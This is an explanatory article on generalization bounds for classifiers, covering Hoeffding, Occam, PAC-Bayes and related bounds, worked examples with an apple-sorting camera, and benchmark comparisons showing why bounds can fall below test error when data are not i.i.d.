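# Why generalization bounds for classifiers can fall below real test error when data are not i.i.d.

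## What does a generalization bound promise, and what does it assume?

A generalization bound is an upper limit on how often a classifier will err on new examples, computed from its errors on examples already at hand. A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Most classifiers are trained by an algorithm that adjusts the rule until it fits a set of examples with known answers. A good fit proves little on its own, because a program that memorizes every training example gets all of them right but may do no better than guessing on the next one. Generalization bounds are theorems about how well a good fit carries over to new examples. Wassily Hoeffding published the inequality behind the simplest of them in 1963, and Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed much of the wider theory in the 1960s and 1970s.

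The theorems assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Real data often violate this assumption, and a classifier's error on new data can then exceed the bound.

### Bound, true error and test error

Suppose a fruit packer has a camera above a conveyor belt and wants a classifier that labels each apple bruised or sound. The packer trains one on 40,000 photographs, and it mislabels 1,200 of them, a training error of 3%. On 10,000 other photographs not used in training, it mislabels 500, a test error of 5%.

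The true error is the probability that the classifier errs on a new photograph from a stated distribution, here the pictures that this camera takes of this packer's apples. (Other authors call it the risk, the population error or the generalization error.) Nobody can observe it directly, so we can only estimate it from a sample. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* compares the true error to the average height of a large population, which nobody can know without measuring every person.

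The bound is different again. The packer computes it from a sample, but it is a statement about the true error. For these 10,000 photographs it will come to 6.2%, as shown below. Now suppose that next month the packer checks 2,000 new apples by hand and finds that the classifier got 180 of them wrong, a test error of 9%. This does not strictly contradict the bound, because the theorem connects 6.2% with the true error and makes no mention of next month's sample. The new test error bears on the matter only as a second estimate of the true error, and only if the new apples come from the same distribution as the old ones. (A small test set can also land above the bound by luck.)

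### The form of the guarantee

Nearly all such bounds have the same shape. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data,

true error ≤ measured error + slack.

The measured error is the fraction of examples in the calculation that the classifier gets wrong. The slack allows for the chance that those examples were unusually easy. The user picks the confidence parameter δ, commonly 0.05.

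The probability in the bound refers to the draw of the sample, while the true error stays fixed. Zhu (2019), in *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, considers every sample of size n that one could have drawn. A sample is good if the true error exceeds the measured error by no more than the slack, and bad otherwise. The theorem limits the probability of drawing a bad sample to δ. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, puts the same point in terms of the measured error, which with high probability does not underestimate the true error by more than the slack. So once the packer has a particular set of 10,000 photographs, the figure of 6.2% is either right or wrong, and the 95% describes the method that produced it.

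Some bounds will therefore be false even when the assumptions hold. If twenty packers each compute a bound at δ = 0.05, one of them may well get a false one, even though all the data met the assumptions and nobody made a mistake. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the failure rate for the sharpest bound of this kind, which uses exact binomial probabilities, as exactly δ whenever the true error is large enough. A misleading sample also can't be recognized from the sample alone. In Seldin's example, a fair coin comes up heads a thousand times in a row, and someone who did not know the coin was fair could not tell that the flips had misled them.

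### Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed classifier

The simplest case is a single classifier that somebody fixed before looking at the n examples in question. Each example then works like the flip of a biased coin, with the true error as the probability of a mistake, and the measured error is the average of n flips. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can fall below its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

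true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For the packer, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3.0, so the slack is √(3.0/20,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. The bound is 5% + 1.2% = 6.2%.

Ten thousand examples is a realistic test set size, used in many popular benchmarks according to *Generalization in Classification*. For δ = 0.05, Zhu gives a slack of 39 points with 10 examples, 12 with 100 and 4 with 1,000. Because the slack shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many examples, and reducing it from 1.2 points to 1.0 takes about 15,000 in total. Changing δ has a smaller effect. If the packer wanted a fifty times smaller risk of failure, with δ = 0.001 instead of 0.05, the slack with 10,000 examples would rise only from 1.2 points to 1.9.

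The formula requires the classifier to be fixed before it is tested. If the packer had tried several classifiers on the 10,000 photographs and kept the best, its 5% error would partly reflect luck on those photographs, and the formula would not apply. Seldin stresses that calling data a test set does not help if you used them to choose the classifier. Other bounds allow for such choices, but they are looser.

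### The two halves of i.i.d.

Examples are independent if no example carries information about another. Weather on successive days is not independent, since a wet Tuesday makes a wet Wednesday more likely. Langford uses weather as an illustration, with a classifier that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 recorded days. He concedes that independence is "not perfectly satisfied" in this example but considers it a reasonable approximation for days that are well apart, which would not hold for 100 consecutive days.

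Examples are identically distributed if all of them, old and new, come from one distribution. A change of equipment commonly violates this assumption. If the packer replaces the camera after training, the new pictures may differ in colour and sharpness from those used to compute the bound, even if they are independent of one another. The classifier's own predictions can also change the distribution. In Seldin's example, a system predicts congestion on a network link, and operators reroute traffic based on its predictions, so the traffic no longer matches what the system learned from.

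The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses the two conditions in different places. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the classifier errs on example i and 0 otherwise, let p be the true error, and let ε be the slack. The bound fails when the average of the Zᵢ is more than ε below p.

1. Pick any positive number λ. The average lies at least ε below p exactly when the product of the n terms e^(λ(p − Zᵢ)) is at least e^(λnε). Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its expected value divided by that level, then limits the probability of failure to the expected value of the product divided by e^(λnε).
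2. Independence turns the expected value of the product into the product of the n expected values.
3. Each of those is at most e^(λ²/8), because Zᵢ stays between 0 and 1. The probability of failure is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε).
4. The best choice is λ = 4ε, which gives e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε yields the slack formula.

Without independence, we cannot use step 2. Seldin adds that this is more than a gap in the proof, since one can construct dependent examples whose average does not approach its expected value as their number grows. As an extreme case, suppose the true error is 6% and a fault in the packer's software saves one randomly chosen photograph 10,000 times. Each copy on its own has the right distribution. But with probability 94% the classifier gets that photograph right, so the measured error is 0% and the bound is 1.2%. The bound therefore falls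 below the true error in 94% of draws, when it should do so in at most 5%.

The steps use identical distribution only in having a single p, if at all. Seldin states the theorem for independent variables that may each have a different expected value, and the observed average then stays close to the average of those values. Identical distribution links that average to the expected error on the next example. Suppose that half of the 10,000 photographs come from an old camera, on which the classifier errs 4% of the time, and half from a new one, on which it errs 8% of the time. The measured error will be close to 6% and the bound close to 7.2%, which is sound for the even mixture of the two cameras. If the packer then scraps the old camera, the true error becomes 8%, which is above the bound even without an unlucky draw. A larger sample of the same mixture would only bring the bound closer to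 6%, further below the new true error.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition that often replaces i.i.d. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally describes a set of examples as exchangeable if it is "equally likely to appear in any order". Independent examples from one distribution are always exchangeable. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that the converse fails, because exchangeable examples share one distribution but can depend on each other. In a shuffled deck, for example, every card has the same chance of being an ace, but an ace on top makes an ace in second place less likely. The same can happen with apples if the packer picks one orchard at random each morning and takes the whole day's fruit from it. The day's apples are equally likely to come in any order, but a badly bruised first apple makes bruises on the rest more likely.

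Shuffling a finite list makes its order exchangeable but doesn't make the items independent. Hoeffding proved that his inequality also holds for random draws without replacement from a finite pool. In that case, the inequality limits how far the sample average is likely to be from the pool's average, which may not resemble the average for apples that arrive next month.

### An assumption that data cannot confirm

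Langford's results hold for any type of classifier and any distribution, including one in which the same input can have different correct labels. Anyone applying them can count the examples and the mistakes, and can check records to see whether the classifier was fixed beforehand. The i.i.d. condition, that the examples come independently from the distribution, is what Langford calls the "only unverifiable assumption" in his tutorial. He writes that the strength of every result there depends on this assumption being correct, and he leaves it to whoever applies the theory to judge, case by case, whether it holds.

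The i.i.d. assumption cannot be verified, although data can count against it, for instance when mistakes arrive in clusters. A sample without visible clusters may still have some form of dependence that nobody thought to look for. The part of the assumption about future data cannot be checked at all when the bound is calculated, because those data do not exist yet.

Generalization bounds are known for being far too high, which is why it is surprising when one falls below the true error. *Generalization in Classification* reports that guarantees given in advance for deep neural networks seem to require an absurd number of examples, perhaps trillions, though such networks often do well with thousands. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory textbook, describes bounds based on counting a network's parameters as often vacuous, meaning so high that they rule nothing out.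 Tight bounds for such networks were still a goal in late 2026. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) derives a tight bound by assuming that the model is linear, and offers only a possible route to the general case.

The packer's bound avoids most of this excess because it concerns one fixed classifier, but it is still loose. Hoeffding's formula has to allow for a classifier that is wrong half the time, whose measured error fluctuates most. If the true error were 6%, fewer than one i.i.d. sample in a million would give a bound below it. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the 9% error on next month's apples either, since with a true error of 6.2% or less, 2,000 independent apples would produce 180 or more mistakes less than once in 100,000 tries. The bound was therefore too low for those apples, even though such bounds are known for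 being too high.

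## How is an upper bound on a classifier's error computed from data?

The packer's bound of 6.2% applied to one classifier, fixed before anyone looked at the 10,000 photographs, and came from a simple formula. Some other methods calculate the same bound more exactly. Others let the packer choose the classifier after seeing the data, but then either the slack grows or the bound applies to a different classifier from the one the packer wants to use. All the methods below assume i.i.d. examples.

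### An exact bound from a test set

Since each example works like the flip of a biased coin, a fixed classifier's number of mistakes on n examples follows a binomial distribution. Hoeffding's formula only approximates the tail of that distribution. A computer can work with the tail itself, using a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934:

1. Count the mistakes k among the n test examples.
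2. Take a candidate value p for the true error, starting at k/n, and calculate the probability that a classifier with this true error makes k mistakes or fewer.
3. Raise p until that probability has fallen to δ. The value reached is the bound.

The upper bound is below the classifier's true error only if the sample contains so few mistakes that, given that true error, the probability of seeing that few or fewer is at most δ.

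Langford works through an example with a classifier that always predicts "no rain" and errs on 38 of 100 days. He sets δ = 0.1 and splits it equally between an upper and a lower limit, so each has a failure probability of 0.05. The square-root formula gives a slack of √(ln 20 / 200) ≈ 0.12 on either side, for an interval from 0.26 to 0.50. The exact calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47. Only the exact interval lies entirely below 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip.

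For the packer, 500 mistakes in 10,000 photographs give an exact bound of 5.4% at δ = 0.05, compared with 6.2% from the square-root formula. The gap between the two bounds grows as the measured error approaches zero. With no mistakes in 10,000 photographs, the exact bound is at most ln(1/δ)/n, or 0.03%, while the square-root formula gives 1.2%.

Between the two lies a formula that many later bounds share. It compares two error rates, q and p, through the quantity

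kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when q and p are equal and grows as they move apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, either the true error is no higher than the measured error or

kl(measured error ‖ true error) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

The upper bound is the largest true error that satisfies the inequality. For the packer, this is 5.6%, nearly as tight as the exact figure. Hoeffding's formula follows from the same inequality because kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)².

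Like Hoeffding's formula, both of these bounds cover only one classifier, fixed before the test examples are seen. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) points out that examples used for the test cannot also be used for training, which is a drawback when examples are scarce.

### The Occam bound: choosing from a list

The same formula does not give a reliable bound when applied to the training examples. For any one classifier, the guarantee fails with probability at most δ, but among many classifiers some guarantees will fail, and training tends to pick the classifiers whose guarantees fail.

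Suppose the packer has 1,000 classifiers that label apples by coin flip, each with a true error of 50%, and tests them all on the same 100 photographs. At δ = 0.05 the slack is 12.2 points, so a classifier gets a bound below 50% only if it makes 37 mistakes or fewer. The probability of this is 0.6% for one classifier, so it will happen to about six of the 1,000. If the packer keeps the classifier with the fewest mistakes, its bound will almost certainly be below its true error. The photographs were i.i.d. and the formula was correct for each classifier on its own, but the bound failed because the packer chose the classifier by its score on those photographs.

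The remedy is to divide the allowed probability of failure among all the classifiers that training might produce. This works because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound).

1. Before seeing the data, list the possible classifiers and give each classifier c a weight P(c), so that the weights add up to at most 1.
2. Allow c a failure probability of δP(c) instead of δ. Hoeffding's inequality for this one classifier then needs a slack of √(ln(1/(δP(c))) / (2n)).
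3. Add up the failure probabilities. The chance that the bound is wrong for even one classifier on the list is at most the sum of all the δP(c), which is at most δ.

The logarithm splits into two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier on the list at once,

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The bound holds for all the classifiers at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks. This means the same examples can be used both to train and to compute the bound. In the coin-flip case, P(c) is 1/1,000 and the slack becomes √((6.9 + 3.0)/200), or 22 points. If the luckiest classifier made 35 mistakes, its bound is 57%, which is above its true error of 50%.

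This is the Occam's razor bound. The name comes from a common choice of weights, which favours classifiers with short descriptions. If a file of b bits specifies the classifier, one can set P(c) = 2^(−b), provided that no valid file is the beginning of another. Suppose the packer's classifier, with its training error of 3% on 40,000 photographs, fits into 1,000 bits. Then ln(1/P(c)) is 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693, the slack is √(696/80,000), or 9.3 points, and the bound is 12.3%. Guan and colleagues state the theorem in the sharper form

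kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)) / n,

which lowers the packer's bound to 7.3%.

Bounds of this kind are often vacuous for neural networks because the slack grows with the length of the classifier's description. In the square-root form, the slack on 40,000 examples reaches 100 percentage points at about 115,000 bits, or 14 kilobytes, while a network with a million parameters usually takes up megabytes. One can compress the network first, but the bound then applies to the compressed network, whose predictions may differ from those of the original.

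Only the list of classifiers and their weights have to be fixed before training. If someone chose the weights after training and gave all the weight to the selected classifier, ln(1/P(c)) would be zero and the formula would reduce to the one that failed for the coin flippers. Langford proved that the Occam bound cannot be improved without further information about the problem.

### PAC-Bayes bounds: a randomized classifier

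The Occam bound grows with every bit in the classifier's description, including bits that barely affect its predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid much of this growth, but they apply to a randomized classifier, which draws one of several fixed classifiers at random for each prediction.

The user fixes a probability distribution P over classifiers before seeing the data. This is the prior. Training then produces a second distribution Q, the posterior, and the randomized classifier draws from Q. Despite the Bayesian names, the prior need not express anybody's beliefs, and a badly chosen one makes the bound loose but not wrong. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

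KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(c) ln(Q(c)/P(c)),

with the sum running over all classifiers. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on classifiers to which P gave little weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors at once,

kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

Both errors here are averages over classifiers drawn from Q. The proof has four steps.

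1. For any fixed classifier, the expected value of e^(n·kl(training error ‖ true error)) over the draw of the data is at most 2√n. This step uses the i.i.d. assumption.
2. Average that exponential over the prior. Since the prior does not depend on the data, the expected value of the average is also at most 2√n, and by Markov's inequality the average exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ.
3. Move from the prior to the posterior. For any quantity X that depends on the classifier, the average of X under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^X under P. This inequality, named after Donsker and Varadhan, holds for every Q, including one that depends on the data.
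4. Because kl is a convex function, its value at the two average errors is at most its average value over the individual classifiers.

Suppose that only 300 of the bits in the packer's 1,000-bit classifier matter much, and that giving the other 700 random values raises the average training error from 3% to 4%. If the prior is uniform over all 2^1,000 files and the posterior is uniform over the 2^700 files that share the 300 important bits, then KL(Q‖P) is 300 × ln 2 ≈ 208. The corresponding term in the Occam bound is 693, so the new bound is 6.4% instead of 7.3%, despite the higher training error.

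Neural networks and many other classifiers have continuous weights instead of bits. *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds* (Kääriäinen and Langford, 2005) uses a version for linear classifiers, which weight each input feature and add up the results. The prior is a normal distribution centred on zero. The posterior is the same distribution shifted by a distance μ in the direction of the trained weights, so the KL divergence is μ²/2. A larger shift makes the randomly drawn classifiers agree more with the trained one, which usually lowers the average training error, but it also raises the divergence. Since the theorem holds for all posteriors at once, the user can try every value of μ and keep the lowest bound.

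Guan and colleagues observe that if the posterior puts all its weight on one classifier, the theorem reduces to the Occam bound with an extra ln(2√n) in the numerator. For the packer, this term raises the numerator from 696 to 702. Guan and colleagues also derive bounds that approach the Occam bound without the extra term when the prior is uniform over a finite list of classifiers.

Few people want to deploy a classifier that answers at random, so with two categories one can instead let the classifiers in Q take a weighted vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, classifiers holding at least half of Q's weight are wrong, so the vote errs at most twice as often as the randomized classifier. This guarantee is safe, but it doubles the packer's 6.4% to 12.8%.

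### Sample compression, cross-validation and bagging

Some training algorithms produce a classifier that depends on only a few of the examples. A support vector machine, for instance, separates two categories with a boundary determined only by the examples nearest to it and any on the wrong side of it. Retraining on those k examples alone reproduces the classifier, so the other n − k examples can act as a test set.

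The catch is that the algorithm chose the k examples after seeing all n. The sample compression bound pays for this choice with a union bound over every possible subset of size k and every possible size, and its slack is

√( (ln(number of subsets of size k) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − k)) ).

With 100 such examples among the packer's 40,000, the slack is 9.4 points, about the same as for a 1,000-bit description. For this bound, the rule that rebuilds a classifier from k examples must be fixed in advance, and the bound applies to the trained classifier itself.

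Cross-validation divides the data into k equal parts and trains k classifiers, each on all parts but one, which serves as its test set. Practitioners commonly average the k test errors and treat the result as an estimate for a final classifier trained on everything. Kääriäinen and Langford object that the k runs are not independent of each other, and that nothing guarantees the final classifier an error close to theirs. They repair the method in stages:

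1. Compute an exact test-set bound for each of the k classifiers on the part that it did not train on, with δ/(2k) in place of δ.
2. Average the k bounds. By the union bound, the average is valid with probability at least 1 − δ/2 for a randomized classifier that picks one of the k at random.
3. Train the final classifier on all the labelled data.
4. Run both the final and the randomized classifier on fresh examples without labels, and count how often they disagree. A binomial bound on the rate of disagreement takes up the remaining δ/2.
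5. Add the two bounds. The final classifier can only be wrong where the randomized one is wrong or where the two disagree.

Suppose the packer divides the 40,000 photographs into ten parts, each of the ten classifiers errs on 5% of the part used to test it, and the final classifier disagrees with the randomized one on 200 of 10,000 unlabelled photographs. The upper bounds are then 6.0% for the randomized classifier's error and 2.3% for the rate of disagreement, so the final classifier's true error is at most 8.3%. The division must not depend on what the examples contain. More parts do not always help. With one example per part, each classifier is tested on a single photograph and the bound is practically 100%.

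Bagging works similarly, except that each classifier trains on n examples drawn with replacement from the original n. About 63% of the original examples appear in each sample, and the remaining 37% serve as that classifier's test set. The resulting bound can apply to either the final classifier or a vote among the k classifiers.

Another variant, progressive validation, gives the algorithm one example at a time, and the current classifier predicts each example's label before the algorithm trains on it. Every example is used for both testing and training, but the basic bound applies to a classifier drawn at random from all those produced during training, including the early, poorly trained ones.

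### Two recent proposals for trained networks

Most non-vacuous bounds for large networks apply to a compressed, retrained or randomized version of the network. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, aim to bound the error of the unmodified trained network. Their method divides the space of possible examples into K regions, which must be fixed independently of the model and its training data, and counts the training examples in each region. It then adds a slack to the training error. The slack depends on these counts, their total n, K, and a few constants chosen by the user. They applied the method with 200 regions to 30 networks trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training images. With their baseline regions, the slack is 36.65 percentage points for every network.

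The theorem cannot be correct as stated, because it places no condition on how the model depends on its training data. It would therefore cover a program that stores every training image with its label and mislabels every other image. This program would have zero training error and a bound of 36.65%, but its true error would be practically 100%.

The mistake is in a step of the proof that holds the trained model fixed and then treats the training examples in each region as fresh i.i.d. draws, even though the model was fitted to them. That step would be valid for a network chosen without looking at the images, but for such a network Hoeffding's inequality would give a slack of only 0.1 points. All 30 computed figures lie above the networks' test errors, but this is weak support for the theorem, because adding 36.65 points to the training error of any reasonably good network would also give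 a figure above its test error.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, take a different route, through the stability of the training algorithm. If replacing one training example can hardly change the trained model's loss on any example, the model cannot have memorized much, and its training loss should be close to its loss on new data. (The loss is a numerical penalty for bad predictions. The share of mistakes is one possible loss.) Earlier stability bounds relied on constants that are hard to calculate for neural networks. The new method computes a guaranteed limit in place of those constants:

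1. Repeat the training with intervals in place of single numbers. The intervals must be wide enough to contain every parameter's final value whichever k training examples somebody replaces, and whatever replaces them.
2. For each example in a separate validation set, derive the lowest and highest loss that these intervals allow. The average difference, plus an allowance for the limited size of the validation set, limits how far the replacements can change the loss.
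3. Do this for several values of k, multiply the limit for a dataset with k replacements by e^(−βk), and take the largest result. The user fixes the positive number β beforehand.
4. Multiply that result by exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8). With the default β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, this factor is about 3.9.

The last two steps are needed because a result that is stable on one dataset may not be stable on others. With the discounting in step 3, replacing one example changes the result by a factor of at most e^β. The result for the given dataset is then unlikely to be far below what is typical, and the factor in step 4 accounts for the difference.

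One interval run is enough to give a valid limit, and a few more can tighten it. Deep networks and long training widen the intervals and can make the limit vacuous. The limit applies to the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data, averaged over all training sets of that size, not to the error of the model at hand. The average gap could be one point while the gap for the packer's own model is three. In an appendix, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a looser limit on the actual model's gap.

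### Minimax risk classifiers

In the methods so far, someone trains a classifier and calculates a bound for it as a separate step. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, merged the two. Their minimax risk classifiers come out of training with upper and lower bounds on their own error. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, give the fuller account, which runs as follows:

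1. Fix a set of features, numbers calculated from an input and its label. One feature might be the amount of brown in a photograph if the label is "bruised", and zero otherwise.
2. Calculate the average τ of each feature over the training examples, and choose an allowance λ for the error in each average.
3. Consider every distribution under which the expected value of each feature lies within λ of τ. These distributions form the uncertainty set.
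4. Find the classification rule whose highest error over the uncertainty set is as low as possible. That highest error, the minimax risk, is the upper bound.

The search in step 4 sounds hopeless, since it ranges over all classification rules and a vast set of distributions. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that it reduces to finding one coefficient μ per feature that minimizes

1 − Σ τμ + φ(μ) + Σ λ|μ|,

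with both sums running over the features. The term φ(μ) depends on the highest scores that the coefficients give to any possible input. The whole expression is convex, so standard methods can find its minimum, which equals the minimax risk.

The minimax risk is the randomized rule's highest error over the uncertainty set, so it is at least the rule's true error if the true distribution belongs to the set. The corresponding deterministic rule errs at most twice as often as the randomized one, and a second optimization can bound its error separately.

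The calculation uses the sample in three places. The averages τ estimate the unknown expected values of the features. The allowances λ allow for the unknown errors in those averages, and usually depend on the features' variances in the sample. In φ(μ), the training inputs replace the set of all possible inputs. Mazuelas and colleagues show that the error from this substitution shrinks as the number of training inputs grows.

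The guarantee depends on the size of the allowances, λ. A theorem in the 2022 paper gives allowances large enough for the uncertainty set to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. For features between −1 and 1, each allowance is √(2 ln(2FY/δ)/n), where F is the number of features per label and Y is the number of labels. In most of their experiments, however, Mazuelas and colleagues set λ to 0.3 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical distance between a sample average and its expected value. With their 500 random features, two labels and δ = 0.05, the theorem's allowance is at least fifteen times as large. The average of a single feature falls within 0.3 standard errors of its expected value only about a quarter of the time, so all the averages are unlikely to do so at once.

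They chose small allowances deliberately, because large ones make for worse classifiers. The damage to the bound is limited, since they also prove that

true error ≤ minimax risk + Σ (error in τ − λ)|μ|.

Averages that fall outside their allowance thus raise the true error only in proportion to their coefficients. In the experiments, the minimax risk was mostly close to the error. To get a guarantee, one can replace the unknown error in τ with the proven allowance and add the resulting sum to the minimax risk.

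Later versions also set λ by convention. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025), whose method combines many simple rules into one classifier, uses 1/√n by default and suggests cross-validation as an alternative. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2025) uses 0.01 times the sample standard deviation for datasets of very different sizes. Its solver also stops once no constraint is violated by more than 0.01. According to a theorem in the paper, this can leave the computed figure up to one percentage point below the minimax risk, though the difference was far smaller in the paper's tests.

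### Proved bounds and estimated bounds

A proved bound contains only quantities that the user can calculate or has fixed in advance, and its slack covers all sampling error. An estimated bound starts from a similar theorem with an unknown constant or expectation, which the user replaces with its sample value as if that value were exact. The minimax risk with λ set to 0.3 standard errors is an estimated bound. Mazuelas and colleagues likewise distinguish "provably valid performance guarantees" from approximate ones.

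The most familiar example is the rule of adding two standard errors to the test error. The correct standard error depends on the true error, which is unknown, so the rule uses the measured error instead. Langford calls the results "fundamentally misleading" when errors are rare. Suppose a classifier with a true error of 1% is tested on 100 i.i.d. examples. With probability 37% it makes no mistakes, and the estimated standard error and the bound are both zero. The bound therefore falls below the true error in more than a third of such test sets, while users of the rule expect this in about one in forty. The exact binomial bound for no mistakes in 100 examples is 3.0% at δ = 0.05.

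Using a sample value does not by itself spoil a bound, as long as the slack also allows for the error in that value. The empirical Bernstein bound, which appears in both the 2022 paper on minimax risk classifiers and the work of Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, uses the sample variance v in a slack of

√(2v ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The second term accounts for the chance that the sample variance is below the true variance. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 100 examples, the first term is zero and the second gives a bound of 8.7%. This proven bound is much looser than the exact figure.

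The same choice arises with stability bounds. Their constants describe how the algorithm would behave on datasets that nobody has drawn, so researchers may estimate them from a few training runs. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker argue that such approximations make the bounds tighter but no longer guaranteed to hold, and in their tests on synthetic data one estimated stability bound repeatedly fell below the gap it was meant to limit. An estimated bound can therefore fail with probability far above δ even when the data are i.i.d., and a test error above it is not evidence of dependence or distribution shift until someone has ruled out the estimate as the cause.

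## How do computed bounds compare with test error on benchmark datasets?

True error cannot be measured directly, so researchers compare a bound with the error on examples not used to compute the bound. On public benchmark datasets, the average bound is almost always higher than the average test error. The difference ranges from about 30 percentage points on small datasets to a fraction of a point on large ones. However, most of these comparisons draw the test examples at random from the same dataset as the other examples, so the two sets are unlikely to differ much.

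### Test-set bounds on 29 problems

In 2005, Kääriäinen and Langford tested several kinds of bound on 29 pairs of a dataset and a learning algorithm. The algorithms were C4.5, which builds decision trees, and two programs that train support vector machines (SVMs). For the test-set bound, each run had three steps:

1. Set aside a random 10% of the examples to measure the error.
2. Train the classifier on a random 90% of the remaining examples.
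3. Count its mistakes on the other 10% of them, and compute the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.01.

They repeated this ten times with new random splits and reported the averages. Eight of the 29 results are:

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Algorithm | Test error (%) | Bound (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | heart disease | SVM | 20.37 | 50.10 | 29.73 |
| vote | party of a member of Congress | C4.5 | 4.55 | 22.99 | 18.44 |
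| diabetes | diabetes | SVM | 19.22 | 36.90 | 17.68 |
| monk1 | an artificial logical rule | C4.5 | 0.00 | 8.80 | 8.80 |
| usps | handwritten digits from mail | SVM | 1.84 | 3.17 | 1.33 |
| mnist | handwritten digits | SVM | 1.72 | 2.09 | 0.37 |
| census-income | income above a threshold | C4.5 | 4.61 | 4.93 | 0.32 |
| covtype | type of forest | C4.5 | 5.69 | 5.91 | 0.22 |

The average bound is above the average error in all 29 cases. The same is true of the other bounds that Kääriäinen and Langford tried, which brings the total to 248 averages.

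The difference between the bound and the test error depends mostly on the number of test examples. The heart dataset has 270 examples, so each bound came from about 24 of them. Covtype has more than half a million, so more than 50,000 were available for the bound. On monk1, C4.5 made no mistakes, and its bound of 8.80% is exactly the binomial bound for 50 examples without a mistake, so the whole difference comes from the size of the test set.

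An average over ten runs can hide individual failures. With δ = 0.01, about three of the 290 test-set bounds behind these averages could have been below the true error even if the data were i.i.d. The measured error would exceed the bound more often, because it is computed on a sample that can be unusually hard. On the larger datasets, this should happen in about one run in twenty, but a ten-run average would almost never show it. The results are therefore good evidence that the bounds are high enough on average, but weak evidence that they fail at a rate of at most δ.

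The other bounds in the experiment show that a method that gives a lower bound can also give a less accurate classifier. Bagging, with its large test sets, gave the lowest bound for 21 of the 29 pairs. On the heart dataset, it reduced the bound from 50.1% to 36.6%. But it also trained each classifier on fewer distinct examples, and on the covtype dataset the error rose from 5.7% to 6.9%.

When the final classifier was trained on all the labelled data, its error on covtype was only 5.5%, but its bound was 12.0%, because the bound also had to cover its disagreement with the classifier used for the test-set bound. On a German credit dataset, the PAC-Bayes version of this bound reached 114%. Kääriäinen and Langford concluded that no single bound was best for both accuracy and reliable error estimation. They recommended a large test set or bagging to anyone who cares more about a reliable error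 estimate than about accuracy.

### Bounds from training examples

Langford's tutorial of the same year compares three bounds for SVMs on eight two-category problems from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. Each problem has between 145 and 1,428 examples. Langford trained on 70% of each dataset and computed a test-set bound from the other 30%, with δ = 0.01. From the training examples he computed a sample compression bound and a PAC-Bayes margin bound, which depends on how far each example lies from the boundary between the categories.

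The margin bound was tight enough to be informative but clearly looser than the test-set bound. Like other PAC-Bayes bounds, it applies only to a randomized version of the classifier. The compression bound was loose, presumably because these SVMs depended on many of their training examples.

Langford points out that this comparison is unfair to a training-set bound, which needs no test set and could use all the data. When he recomputed the margin bound from every example, it improved somewhat but was still looser than the test-set bound. The test errors in his plots come from the same 30% of the examples as the test-set bounds. A test-set bound is above its own test error by construction, so only the bounds from training examples could have fallen below the test error.

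Training-set bounds did better with decision trees. Langford applied the Occam bound to 13 datasets, describing each tree by the sequence of choices the algorithm made while building it. The bound was never vacuous when all the data were used for training. On some of the smaller datasets it was lower than a test-set bound computed from a held-out 20%, because the held-out set contained very few examples.

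Than and Phan published values meant to bound the error of 30 large neural networks on ImageNet, at a nominal confidence of 95%. Their theorem is wrong, as the previous section explained, so these values are not strictly bounds. They took the test errors from PyTorch, the software library that supplied the networks. Those errors were measured on ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 images that the dataset's makers had set aside, so Than and Phan did not randomly split the data themselves.

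When they formed the regions for their method by clustering the validation images, the slack fell from 36.65 points to 26.49. Five of the 30 results with these regions are:

| Network | Training error (%) | Test error (%) | Claimed bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 18.5 | 30.1 | 44.9 |
| ResNet50 V1 | 13.1 | 23.9 | 39.6 |
| Swin Transformer B V2 | 6.4 | 15.9 | 32.9 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 3.8 | 15.6 | 30.3 |
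| Vision Transformer L/16 V1 | 3.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |

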